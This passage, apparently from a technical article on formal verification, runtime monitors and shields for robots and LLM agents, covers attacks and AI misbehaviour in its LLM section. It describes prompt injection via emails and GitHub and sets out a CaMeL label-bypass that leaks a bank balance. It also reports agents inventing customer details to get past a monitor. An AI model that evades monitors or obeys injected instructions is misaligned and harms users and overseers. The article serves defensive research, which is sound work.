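Assumptions can also make more properties provable. The original agent overrode drivers who accelerated in unsafe conditions. Many people think a car should never override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues wrote a version that always obeys the driver. The property is false for this version when any perceptions are allowed, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It becomes true under the two assumptions, which rule out such a driver.

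Real drivers may still behave that way. The researchers therefore wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a notation for sets of event sequences, from which their software generates both the environment model and the monitor. The monitor checks for exactly the behaviour that the proof excluded. In a simple motorway simulator, they made the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the violated assumption at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, but it did not prevent the crash.

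A log like this is useful during testing, because the developer can correct the assumption and verify the agent again. After deployment, the monitor also has to trigger a response, such as handing control to a person or a failsafe system.

### How much time does a monitor have?

A monitor preserves safety only if it detects the change, reacts before an unsafe state becomes unavoidable, and has a fallback that is safe in the new environment. How quickly it must react depends partly on where the agent could be when the change happens. Suppose a monitor on the grid checks the walls at regular intervals and stops the agent if any are missing. In the worst case, the walls disappear just after a check. The table compares three safe layouts.

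| Walls | Where the agent may be | Fewest moves to the hazard without the walls | Longest safe interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), (2,1) | (1,1) | 4 | 3 moves |
| (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) | 3 | 2 moves |
| (2,3), (3,2) | Any open cell except the hazard | 2 | 1 move |

Alloy reports all three layouts as safe, but walls near the start give the monitor more time than walls near the hazard. If the agent slides one more cell after the order to stop, the longest safe interval between checks shrinks by one move in each layout, and in the last layout no interval is short enough. There, the agent can step into (2,3) just after the wall disappears, and by the time the next check detects the gap, the agent can no longer stop before sliding into the hazard. As Gopinath points out, periodic checks cannot protect an assumption that may fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible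 action.

For a braking robot, the calculation uses distances instead of moves. Suppose the robot travels at speed $v$, its brakes take effect $T$ seconds after an obstacle comes into view, and they then slow it at a rate $B$. If the obstacle approaches at speed $u$, the robot has to see it from a distance of at least

$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2B} + u\left(T + \frac{v}{B}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distances the robot covers before and during braking, and the last is how far the obstacle moves in that time.

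A robot with $v = 2$ m/s, $T = 0.5$ s and $B = 2$ m/s² travels 1 m before its brakes take effect and another 1 m while braking, so it stops after 1.5 s. If the obstacle approaches at 0.2 m/s, the robot needs 2.3 m, so a sensor with a range of 3 m is enough. But if the obstacle is a person walking towards it at 1 m/s, the robot needs 3.5 m. It will still be moving when they meet, even if the monitor detects the wrong assumption as soon as the person comes into range. With this sensor, the robot can stop in time only if the obstacle approaches at about 0.67 m/s or less.

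The engineer could instead assume an obstacle speed of 1 m/s from the beginning and limit the robot to 1.7 m/s. The robot would be 15% slower, but its safety would no longer depend on a monitor detecting faster obstacles.

A robot that may accelerate needs a larger margin, because it could speed up until its next decision. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the rule for a train that must not pass a point $e$. The train may always brake, but from position $x$ it may accelerate at rate $A$ only if

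$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \leq e,$$

where $T$ is now the longest time between decisions. The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last is its braking distance from the new speed. The inductive invariant is $x + v^2/2B \leq e$, which means that the train can still stop in time. The proof therefore covers any number of decisions.

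### A fallback that is safe in the new environment

Braking is a common fallback, but it depends on assumptions too. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot's brakes work only half as well, so that $B = 1$ m/s². The robot now needs 3.5 m, more than its sensor range, to stop for an obstacle approaching at 0.2 m/s. If it waits until an obstacle appears, it will brake too late. It should slow to 1.8 m/s as soon as the monitor detects the wet floor.

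Gopinath warns that a fallback cannot simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that one faulty sensor or timing error can affect both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. In its example, a robot carrying a mug has to stop before a restricted area. The robot can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Before the robot continues, something also has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable.

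*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify in advance, for each assumption, which signal the monitor uses, how often it updates, what counts as a violation, what the response is, how quickly it must happen, and who resolves the problem afterwards. For the delivery robot, the monitor might read a range sensor ten times a second and apply the brakes within half a second if an obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s, after which a supervisor restarts the robot. The most critical protection should run on the robot itself, because a connection to a remote monitor may fail.

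### Missed changes and false alarms

Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real change. Suppose a robot's monitor takes ten readings a second, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real violation. If a single positive reading stops the robot, it will stop needlessly about 360 times an hour. Requiring two positive readings in a row reduces this to about four. But if the robot has to react within three readings, the chance of reacting too late rises from 0.1% to about 11%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a dirty lens spoiled every reading, repeating the measurement would not help.

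In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein study similar errors in self-driving cars. They report that object detection rates often drop below two thirds in poor visibility. In their example, a car has to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It may do so only if it detects no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the relevant cells of its map, which requires 635 separate judgements. If each judgement had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting an object that isn't there, an empty lane would seem occupied 47% of the time.

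Their solution is to rewrite the condition using facts that always hold in the world. For example, if every car fills several neighbouring cells, the condition can tolerate an error in one of them. Their algorithm looks for the version that allows the manoeuvre as often as possible when it is safe, while keeping the rate of wrongly allowed manoeuvres below a chosen limit. The decision can then be more reliable than the individual judgements it is based on.

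### Shields

A shield is a program that checks every action in advance and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state, rather than stopping the agent when an assumption fails. On the grid, a shield only has to block the move down from (2,3) and the move right from (3,2). All 128 layouts are then safe, including the 51 that were unsafe without the shield.

This shield doesn't use the positions of the walls, so it still works if they move. But it relies on the hazard being at (3,3) and the agent being unable to move diagonally. If the agent gains diagonal moves, the shield must also block the move from (2,2) to (3,3).

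When the outcome of an action is uncertain, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to avoid lava on a floor where it slips with probability 0.1. The software translates the grid into a PRISM model, computes the shield, and removes the blocked actions from the agent's options. In another, an adversary chases the agent. The software computes the shield as if the adversary always made the worst possible move, so it doesn't need to predict the adversary's moves.

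### When the agent misjudges its own position

A shield can block safe actions and allow unsafe ones if the agent is mistaken about its state. If an agent at (2,3) believes it is at (2,2), the shield will let it move down into the hazard. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) addresses this by having the perception system return a set of possible states. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set is {(2,2), (2,3)}, the shield blocks the move down.

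Conformal prediction, a statistical method, constructs the sets using a sample of images whose true states are known. It guarantees that the set for a new image contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an average of up to 1.5 sets in a 30-step run may leave out the true state. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the sample. Snow on the ground or a dirty camera could violate this requirement, so the method does not protect against every change in the environment.

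The guarantee covers perception but not safety. Scarbro and colleagues also want to guarantee that each allowed action is acceptable with probability $1-\alpha$, but they leave this unproved. It is difficult to prove because a shielded agent visits different states from those in the sample.

They do prove a bound for an agent that always perceives its state correctly. Suppose the shield allows an action only if the agent could afterwards keep its risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps to at most $\lambda$. If the agent starts safely and always has an allowed action, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

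$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting in the experiments, the bound is 96% over 30 steps, so it guarantees very little. Lowering it to 3% would require $\lambda$ to be about 0.001.

The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot to represent an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to estimate which of five positions and which of three headings the robot had. The researchers collected 5,500 images and measured how often each true state produced each set of estimates. PRISM then used these frequencies to calculate the probabilities of leaving the taxiway, getting stuck, and completing up to 30 steps.

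The agent was generally less likely to fail with the conformal shield than with a shield that used a single estimate. Larger sets reduced failures further but made the agent more likely to get stuck with no allowed action. For example, if the aeroplane might be near either edge, a left turn and a right turn could both be too risky. At $1-\alpha = 0.95$, the agent rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield. At 0.99 and above, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

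### Shields that adapt

A fixed shield has to allow for the worst case of anything its designer didn't know. Feng and colleagues prove in advance that a shield is safe for a family of environments, such as trains with unknown braking strength. The shield starts with pessimistic limits and relaxes them as measurements come in. Because the measurements are noisy, each relaxation could be a mistake, but the total risk is capped at $\varepsilon$, so the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

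In a simulation with tracks of unknown slope, an unshielded agent crashed about 100 times during training, while agents with adaptive or fixed shields never crashed. Agents scored 9.1 with the adaptive shield and 5.8 with the fixed one. But the method assumes that the unknown quantities stay constant, and its limits only become looser. If the brakes wore out during a run, the shield would still rely on measurements from when they were new.

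*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that is given the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities while the agent learns. It recomputes the set of allowed actions every 1,000 episodes. A very cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe, so on 5% of steps the agent picks a random action that the shield is not allowed to block.

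In a simulation of flight near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes with the shield and 99% without it. In an aircraft simulation, it was still unsafe in about 8% of episodes with the shield. The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In a test where the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long, a shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead allowed the dangerous road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when it looked 100 steps ahead. The method also assumes that the environment doesn't change, so after a change, old data could cause the shield to make errors.

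*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that responds when an assumption is violated. In one example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high but not when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

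If high water and methane do occur together, a monitor detects the violation and pauses the agent. A program then weakens the assumption just enough to allow what happened and checks whether any controller can still meet the requirements. In the mine none can, so the program also weakens a requirement. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The program then computes a new shield, and the agent resumes.

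In simulations that violated the assumption, agents with the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements every time, while an agent whose fixed shield enforced both original requirements never did. In a second test, based on the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen ran out faster than the specification assumed. The adaptive shield again succeeded every time, while fixed shields based on the original assumption almost always failed.

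These success rates measure only whether the repaired requirements are met, and those may be weaker than the originals. In the mine, for example, the water can keep rising as long as methane is present. The original guarantees may also fail at the moment of the violation, before the repair is complete. The program reports which assumptions and requirements it weakened, so an engineer can judge whether the new requirements are acceptable.

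## Can these methods be applied to agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, such as a function that searches a database or sends an email. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

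Nobody can write a useful formula for what a language model will do next, because it has billions of parameters and its replies are partly random. But verification doesn't need one, just as the Alloy file for the grid didn't need to describe how the agent chooses its moves. The engineer assumes that the model may call any installed tool, with any arguments and in any order, and verifies that the tools, permissions and data flows around it still prevent harm.

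*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes this as treating the language model as a nondeterministic adversary. Such a proof remains valid when the provider releases a new version of the model. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email, because an agent under the attacker's control still has only the same tools.

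For an agent built on a language model, the configuration consists of the installed tools, the labels that describe them, and the policy that restricts their use. The state includes the conversation, the data the tools can access, and the tool calls made so far. A state might be unsafe if a stranger has received private data.

### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a calendar agent and checks the design in Alloy. The agent resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools. `list_events` returns all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends an email to an address.

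In their example, a user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment. The leak comes from combining two tools, since `list_events` puts the private details into the conversation and `send_email` sends them out. It happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

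To find such hazards in advance, Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from fields such as aviation that looks for accidents caused by interactions between components as well as by broken parts. The engineer lists the people the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees, and what each of them values. Each value defines a possible loss, such as a leak of private information for the user, who values privacy, or a late notice for the attendees, who value timely news. The engineer then works out which behaviours could cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent the most important ones.

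These requirements still contain words that a solver can't interpret, such as "essential" and "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore refine them into two specifications:

- All event details are private to people who are not attending, and anything that the agent derives from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient. The user may explicitly confirm privacy labels.
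- Directly after each call to `update_event`, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

The first specification restricts where data may flow, and the second restricts the order of calls. The second is a safety property even though it requires an action, like the ten-minute delivery deadline in the first section.

In the proposed design, a program outside the agent intercepts every tool call. It blocks some flows, requires others, permits some without asking, and refers the rest to the user. For example, the first notice to each attendee needs no confirmation, but including private information requires it. These rules can conflict. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks `send_email` after `list_events`. Combined with the second specification, it would stop the agent from rescheduling anything once it had read the calendar, because every update would require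 an email that the policy blocks.

The program also needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, but it offers only optional hints about this and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for a tool's capabilities (such as read-only or read-write), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. If a tool cannot determine whether a field contains personal information, the label can indicate this and the program can ask the user.

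Their Alloy model describes the execution steps, the tools and the messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. The predicate `private_leak` is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Without policies, the Analyzer quickly finds a trace in which private data leaks into an external email. With policies and steps such as user confirmation, it finds no violation within its bounds. It still finds useful traces, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without revealing anything private, so the policies don't prevent leaks simply by blocking every call.

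The result is preliminary. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that intercepts calls, tested it with a real agent, or measured how much work the labeling takes. They don't report the scope or the number of steps in their check. The check assumes the labels are correct. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but Doshi and colleagues think tools from an open market would need something like certification.

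### When the agent gains a tool

Suppose an engineer has verified an agent that can only read and edit the calendar, and then installs `send_email`, which can write to external addresses. A small Alloy 6 file can represent the tool sets before and after the change:

```alloy
abstract sig Tool {}
one sig ListEvents, UpdateEvent, SendEmail extends Tool {}
sig Installed, Labelled in Tool {}
one sig Agent {
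  var call: lone Tool,
  var seen: set Tool
}

fact Start { no Agent.seen }
fact Steps {
  always {
    Agent.call in Installed
    Agent.seen' = Agent.seen + Agent.call
  }
}

pred leak {
  Agent.call = SendEmail
  ListEvents in Agent.seen
}
pred policy {
  always (Agent.call = SendEmail
          implies no Agent.seen & Labelled)
}
```

`Installed` and `Labelled` have no `var`, so they belong to the configuration. `Labelled` contains the tools whose results carry a "private" label. `call` is the tool the language model calls at this step, if any, and `seen` contains the tools whose results are already in the conversation. The only restriction on the language model is that it must choose an installed tool. A leak occurs when it sends an email after reading the calendar. This definition is cautious because the email might not mention anything private.

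Four checks cover the change:

```alloy
check { Installed = ListEvents + UpdateEvent
        implies always not leak }
check { always not leak }
check { policy and ListEvents in Labelled
        implies always not leak }
check { policy implies always not leak }
```

The first check passes because the original agent can't send email. The second check allows any tool set and fails. In the counterexample, the language model calls `list_events` and then `send_email`. The third check passes because the policy blocks `send_email` once the conversation contains a result with a private label. The fourth check doesn't assume that `list_events` has this label, and it fails with the same counterexample.

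Eight possible tool sets and eight ways to label the three tools give 64 configurations. The policy reduces the number of unsafe configurations from 16 to eight, and `list_events` lacks its label in all eight.

The policy also blocks harmless emails, such as "Can we meet at 3?", if the agent has already read the calendar. One remedy is to replace `list_events` with a tool that returns only the times when the user is busy. Another is to ask the user to confirm each email.

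The same pattern occurs in real software. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which injected instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn that a tool with access to sensitive data and one with network access may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together.

Installing a tool adds transitions but removes none, so only the configurations previously found safe need a new check. For small systems, checking everything again may be simplest, and *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this a strong baseline.

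If an agent can use a permission only a limited number of times, widening that permission can block a legitimate trace as well as allow a forbidden one. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. A monitor counts each call against the first permission that fits. If an engineer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, after which the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A again.

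Their tool tries to prove that everything the agent could do under the old policy is still possible under the new one. On 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't, usually in about a tenth of a second. But preserving workflows doesn't guarantee safety. In an application that should send a report at most once, raising the limit to two kept every workflow but allowed a second send.

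They also look for such violations by searching all sequences of calls up to a chosen length. With six events, the search visited 66,575 nodes in under a second. With eight, it visited 12.3 million and took over two and a half minutes.

### Following private data through a language model

A language model can paraphrase anything in its conversation, so a program can't reliably tell which inputs influenced a given sentence. The cautious solution is to give the output the combined labels of everything the model has read.

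*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) labels data for confidentiality and integrity. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carla may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. An integrity label records whether the data come from a trusted source, and a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. Suppose a malicious email tells the agent to forward the user's messages to an attacker. Once this email is in the conversation, the policy can forbid the agent from sending anything to an external address.

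With labels alone, one untrusted email could prevent the agent from doing much useful work for the rest of the conversation. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, therefore stores untrusted data in a variable. The language model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool. If the agent needs information from the contents, a second language model, which has no access to tools, reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

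Missing labels are another problem. *APPA* (2026) lets engineers label tools gradually and treats missing labels conservatively, so a check that passes with partial labels also passes with complete ones.

A good policy can still fail if the system labels data incorrectly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such a flaw in CaMeL, a leading defence in which a language model writes code that calls the tools. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above some threshold. If code sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks it. But the attacker can use code that changes a public variable only when the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the code changes it, so when the balance is high, the variable stays public and the code can use it to trigger the email.

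Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that changing the secret data doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider can observe, except for what the outsider could learn from a run that never finishes. This holds for any program the agent runs, including code that a language model has just written. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem guarantees that labels follow the data, but engineers still have to choose the right labels and policies.

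### Checks before, during and after a run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for these agents. Fifteen of the studies check safety before the agent acts, eight during the run, and six afterwards. The other nine don't fit any of these categories.

Some agents follow a workflow that the developer has drawn as a graph, which a tool can check in advance. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the graph from four popular frameworks for building agents and combines it with an automaton representing the rule to be checked. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. According to Dantas and colleagues, 27% of the 18 workflows tested had structural defects, and 55% broke a rule about human approval. These workflows were a benchmark for testing the tool, so the percentages don't show how common these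 problems are in practice. The method doesn't work for agents that choose their next step as they go, because they have no fixed graph.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that instead checks each call during the run. It uses an SMT solver to test whether the trace so far, together with the proposed call, satisfies the rules. In one example, a shop's agent must successfully identify a customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. If the language model tries to open the order too early, Agent-C makes it generate a different call.

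Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when asked. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. Across the tests, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

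If the rules are correct and Agent-C intercepts every call, its guarantee covers every run. But it checks only the calls so far, so it may allow a call that leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish its task.

When a rule can't exclude all risk, a monitor can estimate it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state. The calculation doesn't assume that errors in different tools are independent, since that assumption could make the risk look much smaller than it is.

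Other checks classify tools or recorded behaviour, and they can misclassify them. Ravindran and Deochake took eight open-source tools and made a malicious version of each, with the same description but harmful code. They used logical rules to decide which tools to admit, based on the descriptions, system calls and observed effects. The decisions were 88% accurate, or correct for about 14 of the 16 tools. Analysing the source code as well revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules then rejected more harmless tools.

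Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a language model judged other models' plans and detected up to 90% of the errors. Checks like this are useful for finding problems, but they don't prove that an agent is safe. A malicious tool that goes undetected can also undermine a later proof that relies on the tool's description.

### What enforcement costs

Strict policies can stop an agent from doing useful work, but the measured effects vary widely:

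| System and language model | Reported by | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kamath and colleagues | Rose from 71.8% to 75.2% |
| Agent-C with GPT-5 | Kamath and colleagues | Rose from 66.1% to 70.6% |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | Costa and colleagues | 8% more than a basic agent |
| FIDES with o1 | Costa and colleagues | 16% more than a basic agent |
| CaMeL on banking tasks | Garby and colleagues | Fell by half when policy checks were on |

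Agent-C's results improved partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent also follows the rules. Agent-C helps the language model find a permitted alternative, which can turn a failure into a success. The gains for FIDES were measured with policies enforced. When Costa and colleagues turned the policies off, hiding and revealing data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

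Simply blocking calls can be much less effective. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two small open-weight models in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer details to try to get past the monitor and became stuck. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax", but they rate the evidence as very weak because nobody has replicated the study.

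Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that involved GitHub. With medium reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 27 tasks with or without their monitor, so the experiment found no loss of usefulness. It also found no security benefit, because none of the attacks succeeded even without the monitor.

### Harms that depend on meaning

A predicate can easily express "no event details in emails to people who aren't attending", but "nothing embarrassing" is much harder to express. Doshi and colleagues avoid the problem by making all event details private to non-attendees, which protects a lunch as strictly as a medical appointment. A keyword filter would be less restrictive, but one that blocked "STD" would miss "clinic visit".

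Some harms don't involve any forbidden data flow. The calendar agent could send Bob an insulting email using only a permitted tool and data that Bob is allowed to see. A program could detect a wrong meeting time in the email if the template had a separate field for the time, but no similar field exists for insults. An engineer could use a classifier to detect insults, but any guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

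People also state most of their requirements in ordinary language. *FAVA* (2026) treats such instructions as too ambiguous for strict enforcement. It uses a language model to translate each task into structured permissions, and an SMT solver then decides what to authorise. The solver can't correct a mistake in the translation. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

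Experts also leave necessary rules out of policies. The first policy that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote for the report application required the email's text to be public, but didn't require it to come from the report. When they replayed calls from their trials with language models, this policy allowed five emails that it should have blocked. A new rule about the source of the text blocked all five.

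Formal proofs are most practical when a harmful action is easy to identify without interpreting text. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* expects developers to rely on testing for most of an agent's skills and to reserve proofs for a few with serious consequences, such as making payments or changing the structure of a database.

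## What does a proof about the formal model say about the world?

Suppose Alloy finds no way for an agent to leak a user's calendar. To conclude that the real agent won't leak it, an engineer has to reason as follows:

1. Every trace that the formal model allows satisfies the property.
2. Everything that the real agent and its environment do corresponds to a trace that the formal model allows.
3. Therefore, everything that they do satisfies the property.

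In symbols, let $M$ be the set of traces that the formal model allows, $W$ the set of traces that the real system could produce, and $P$ the set of traces that satisfy the property. Then

$$M \subseteq P \;\text{ and }\; W \subseteq M, \;\text{ so }\; W \subseteq P.$$

A verification tool establishes only $M \subseteq P$, the proof premise. It has no access to $W$, so it can't establish $W \subseteq M$, the fit premise. Evidence for the fit premise has to come from inspecting the building, measuring the brakes or reading the tool's source code.

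The formal model may allow traces that never happen, though these can cause false alarms. It must include every trace that could happen. If this fit premise is false, the world may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to believe it is.

### Something in the environment is missing

A formal model contains only what its author puts in. The grid file has no ladders, so Alloy never checks cases where an agent climbs over a wall. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests of Claude models connected to the internet. A proof that assumed isolation would still have been mathematically valid, but it would not have applied to those tests.

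A formal model can also omit physical effects below the level it describes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same memory cells over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. A typical formal model of software has no step in which reading one cell changes another, so a proof about it can't rule out the attack.

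### The obstacle that jumps out of the way

A formal model can include every relevant object and still be wrong about how those objects interact. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an error can lead to a valid safety proof for a dangerous car. The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology and the driving software company Zenseact, studied a controller that has to stop a car before it reaches an obstacle.

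In each cycle of the formal model, the environment places an obstacle ahead of the car, and a driving program requests an acceleration. A safety controller either approves the request or brakes hard, and the car then moves for up to $T$ seconds. The safety property is $x \le x_c$, where $x$ is the car's position and $x_c$ is the obstacle's.

No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. The formal model therefore assumes that the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away:

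$$x_c - x \ge \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is how strongly it brakes. This looks reasonable, since it seems to exclude only situations that no controller could handle.

The safety controller has a flaw. It approves a request if the car could accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision without passing the obstacle, but it doesn't check whether the car could still stop after that.

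In the paper's example, the car is at rest 1 m from an obstacle and the controller decides once per second. The maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and $b$ is 3 m/s². At full acceleration, the car would travel exactly 1 m before the next decision, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has travelled 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 m away.

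If the obstacle stays where it is, the car will hit it. In the formal model, however, the assumption applies again at the start of the next round and requires the obstacle to be at least 0.54 m away. The obstacle therefore jumps forward by at least 0.44 m, and the car drives on. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, accepts a proof that the car never passes the obstacle. The proof contains no logical error, but the formal model has no traces in which the car gets too close and the obstacle stays still.

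Selvaraj and colleagues give a condition that catches this error. Whenever the inductive invariant holds, the environment must be free to leave the obstacle where it is. The faulty proof's invariant, $x \le x_c$, fails this condition. The invariant holds when the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s, but the assumption then forces the obstacle to move.

A stronger invariant, $v^2 \le 2b(x_c - x)$, means the car can still stop in time. It passes the test, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof correctly fails. A corrected controller also leaves room to brake after accelerating, like the rule for trains in the section on monitoring. In the example, it would require 1.67 m of free road and would not let the car set off.

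Assumptions can also make the safety controller redundant. In another version, the assumption is that the driving program never requests an acceleration that would take the car further than its current braking distance before the next decision. KeYmaera X then accepts a safety proof for the same faulty controller, but the proof would also work without the controller. The car in this model never moves. It starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so the assumption rules out any acceleration.

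An empty `run`, the usual check for contradictory facts in Alloy, would not catch an error like this because the formal model still has traces. Selvaraj and colleagues instead require at least one situation in which the invariant would fail without the safety controller.

A published formal model of the European Train Control System passed both tests. The study doesn't show how common the two errors are, and the tests don't detect other kinds of error. A runtime monitor would not make up for the first error, because by the time it detected that the obstacle had not moved, the car could not stop in time.

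### Nobody listed the unsafe outcome

Even if the proof premise and the fit premise are both true, people can still get hurt if the property fails to rule out an outcome they would have called unsafe. The conclusion $W \subseteq P$ is then correct, but $P$ includes harmful traces.

One real case is the report-emailing agent's first policy in the previous section, which lacked a rule about where the text came from. The property $x \le x_c$ has a similar gap. It doesn't cover the traffic behind the car, so a controller that brakes hard on an empty motorway satisfies it.

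A better solver can't find such gaps, because its only information about what people want is the property they wrote. To find them, someone has to compare the property with examples of good and bad behaviour.

### The case against guarantees about the physical world

In 2024, a critique of formal verification for AI safety used the gap between formal model and world to argue that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach for now. The argument has five premises:

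1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical objects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing system of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The check could rule out design errors, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. One analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.
2. The most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers might have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a team at the University of Illinois simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
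3. Even a perfect simulation would need starting data that nobody has. In 2024, Google researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes.
4. AI won't solve these problems in time. It can help to find proofs, but the harder task is to describe the world and define harm. An AI system that could do that might already be dangerous.
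5. It is hard to confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of you. A chip could have a defect or a hidden back door, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the computer that runs it.

The critique concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's physical behaviour over short periods, but that formal verification should still be useful for finding bugs in the code of power plants, spacecraft and AI systems.

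Proofs do apply only to symbols, but so do the mathematical models engineers use to design bridges, and bridges rarely collapse. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims about complexity and data, which assume that a guarantee requires a precise prediction of what will happen.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues reject that assumption. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and they propose to build AI systems around three components:

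- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
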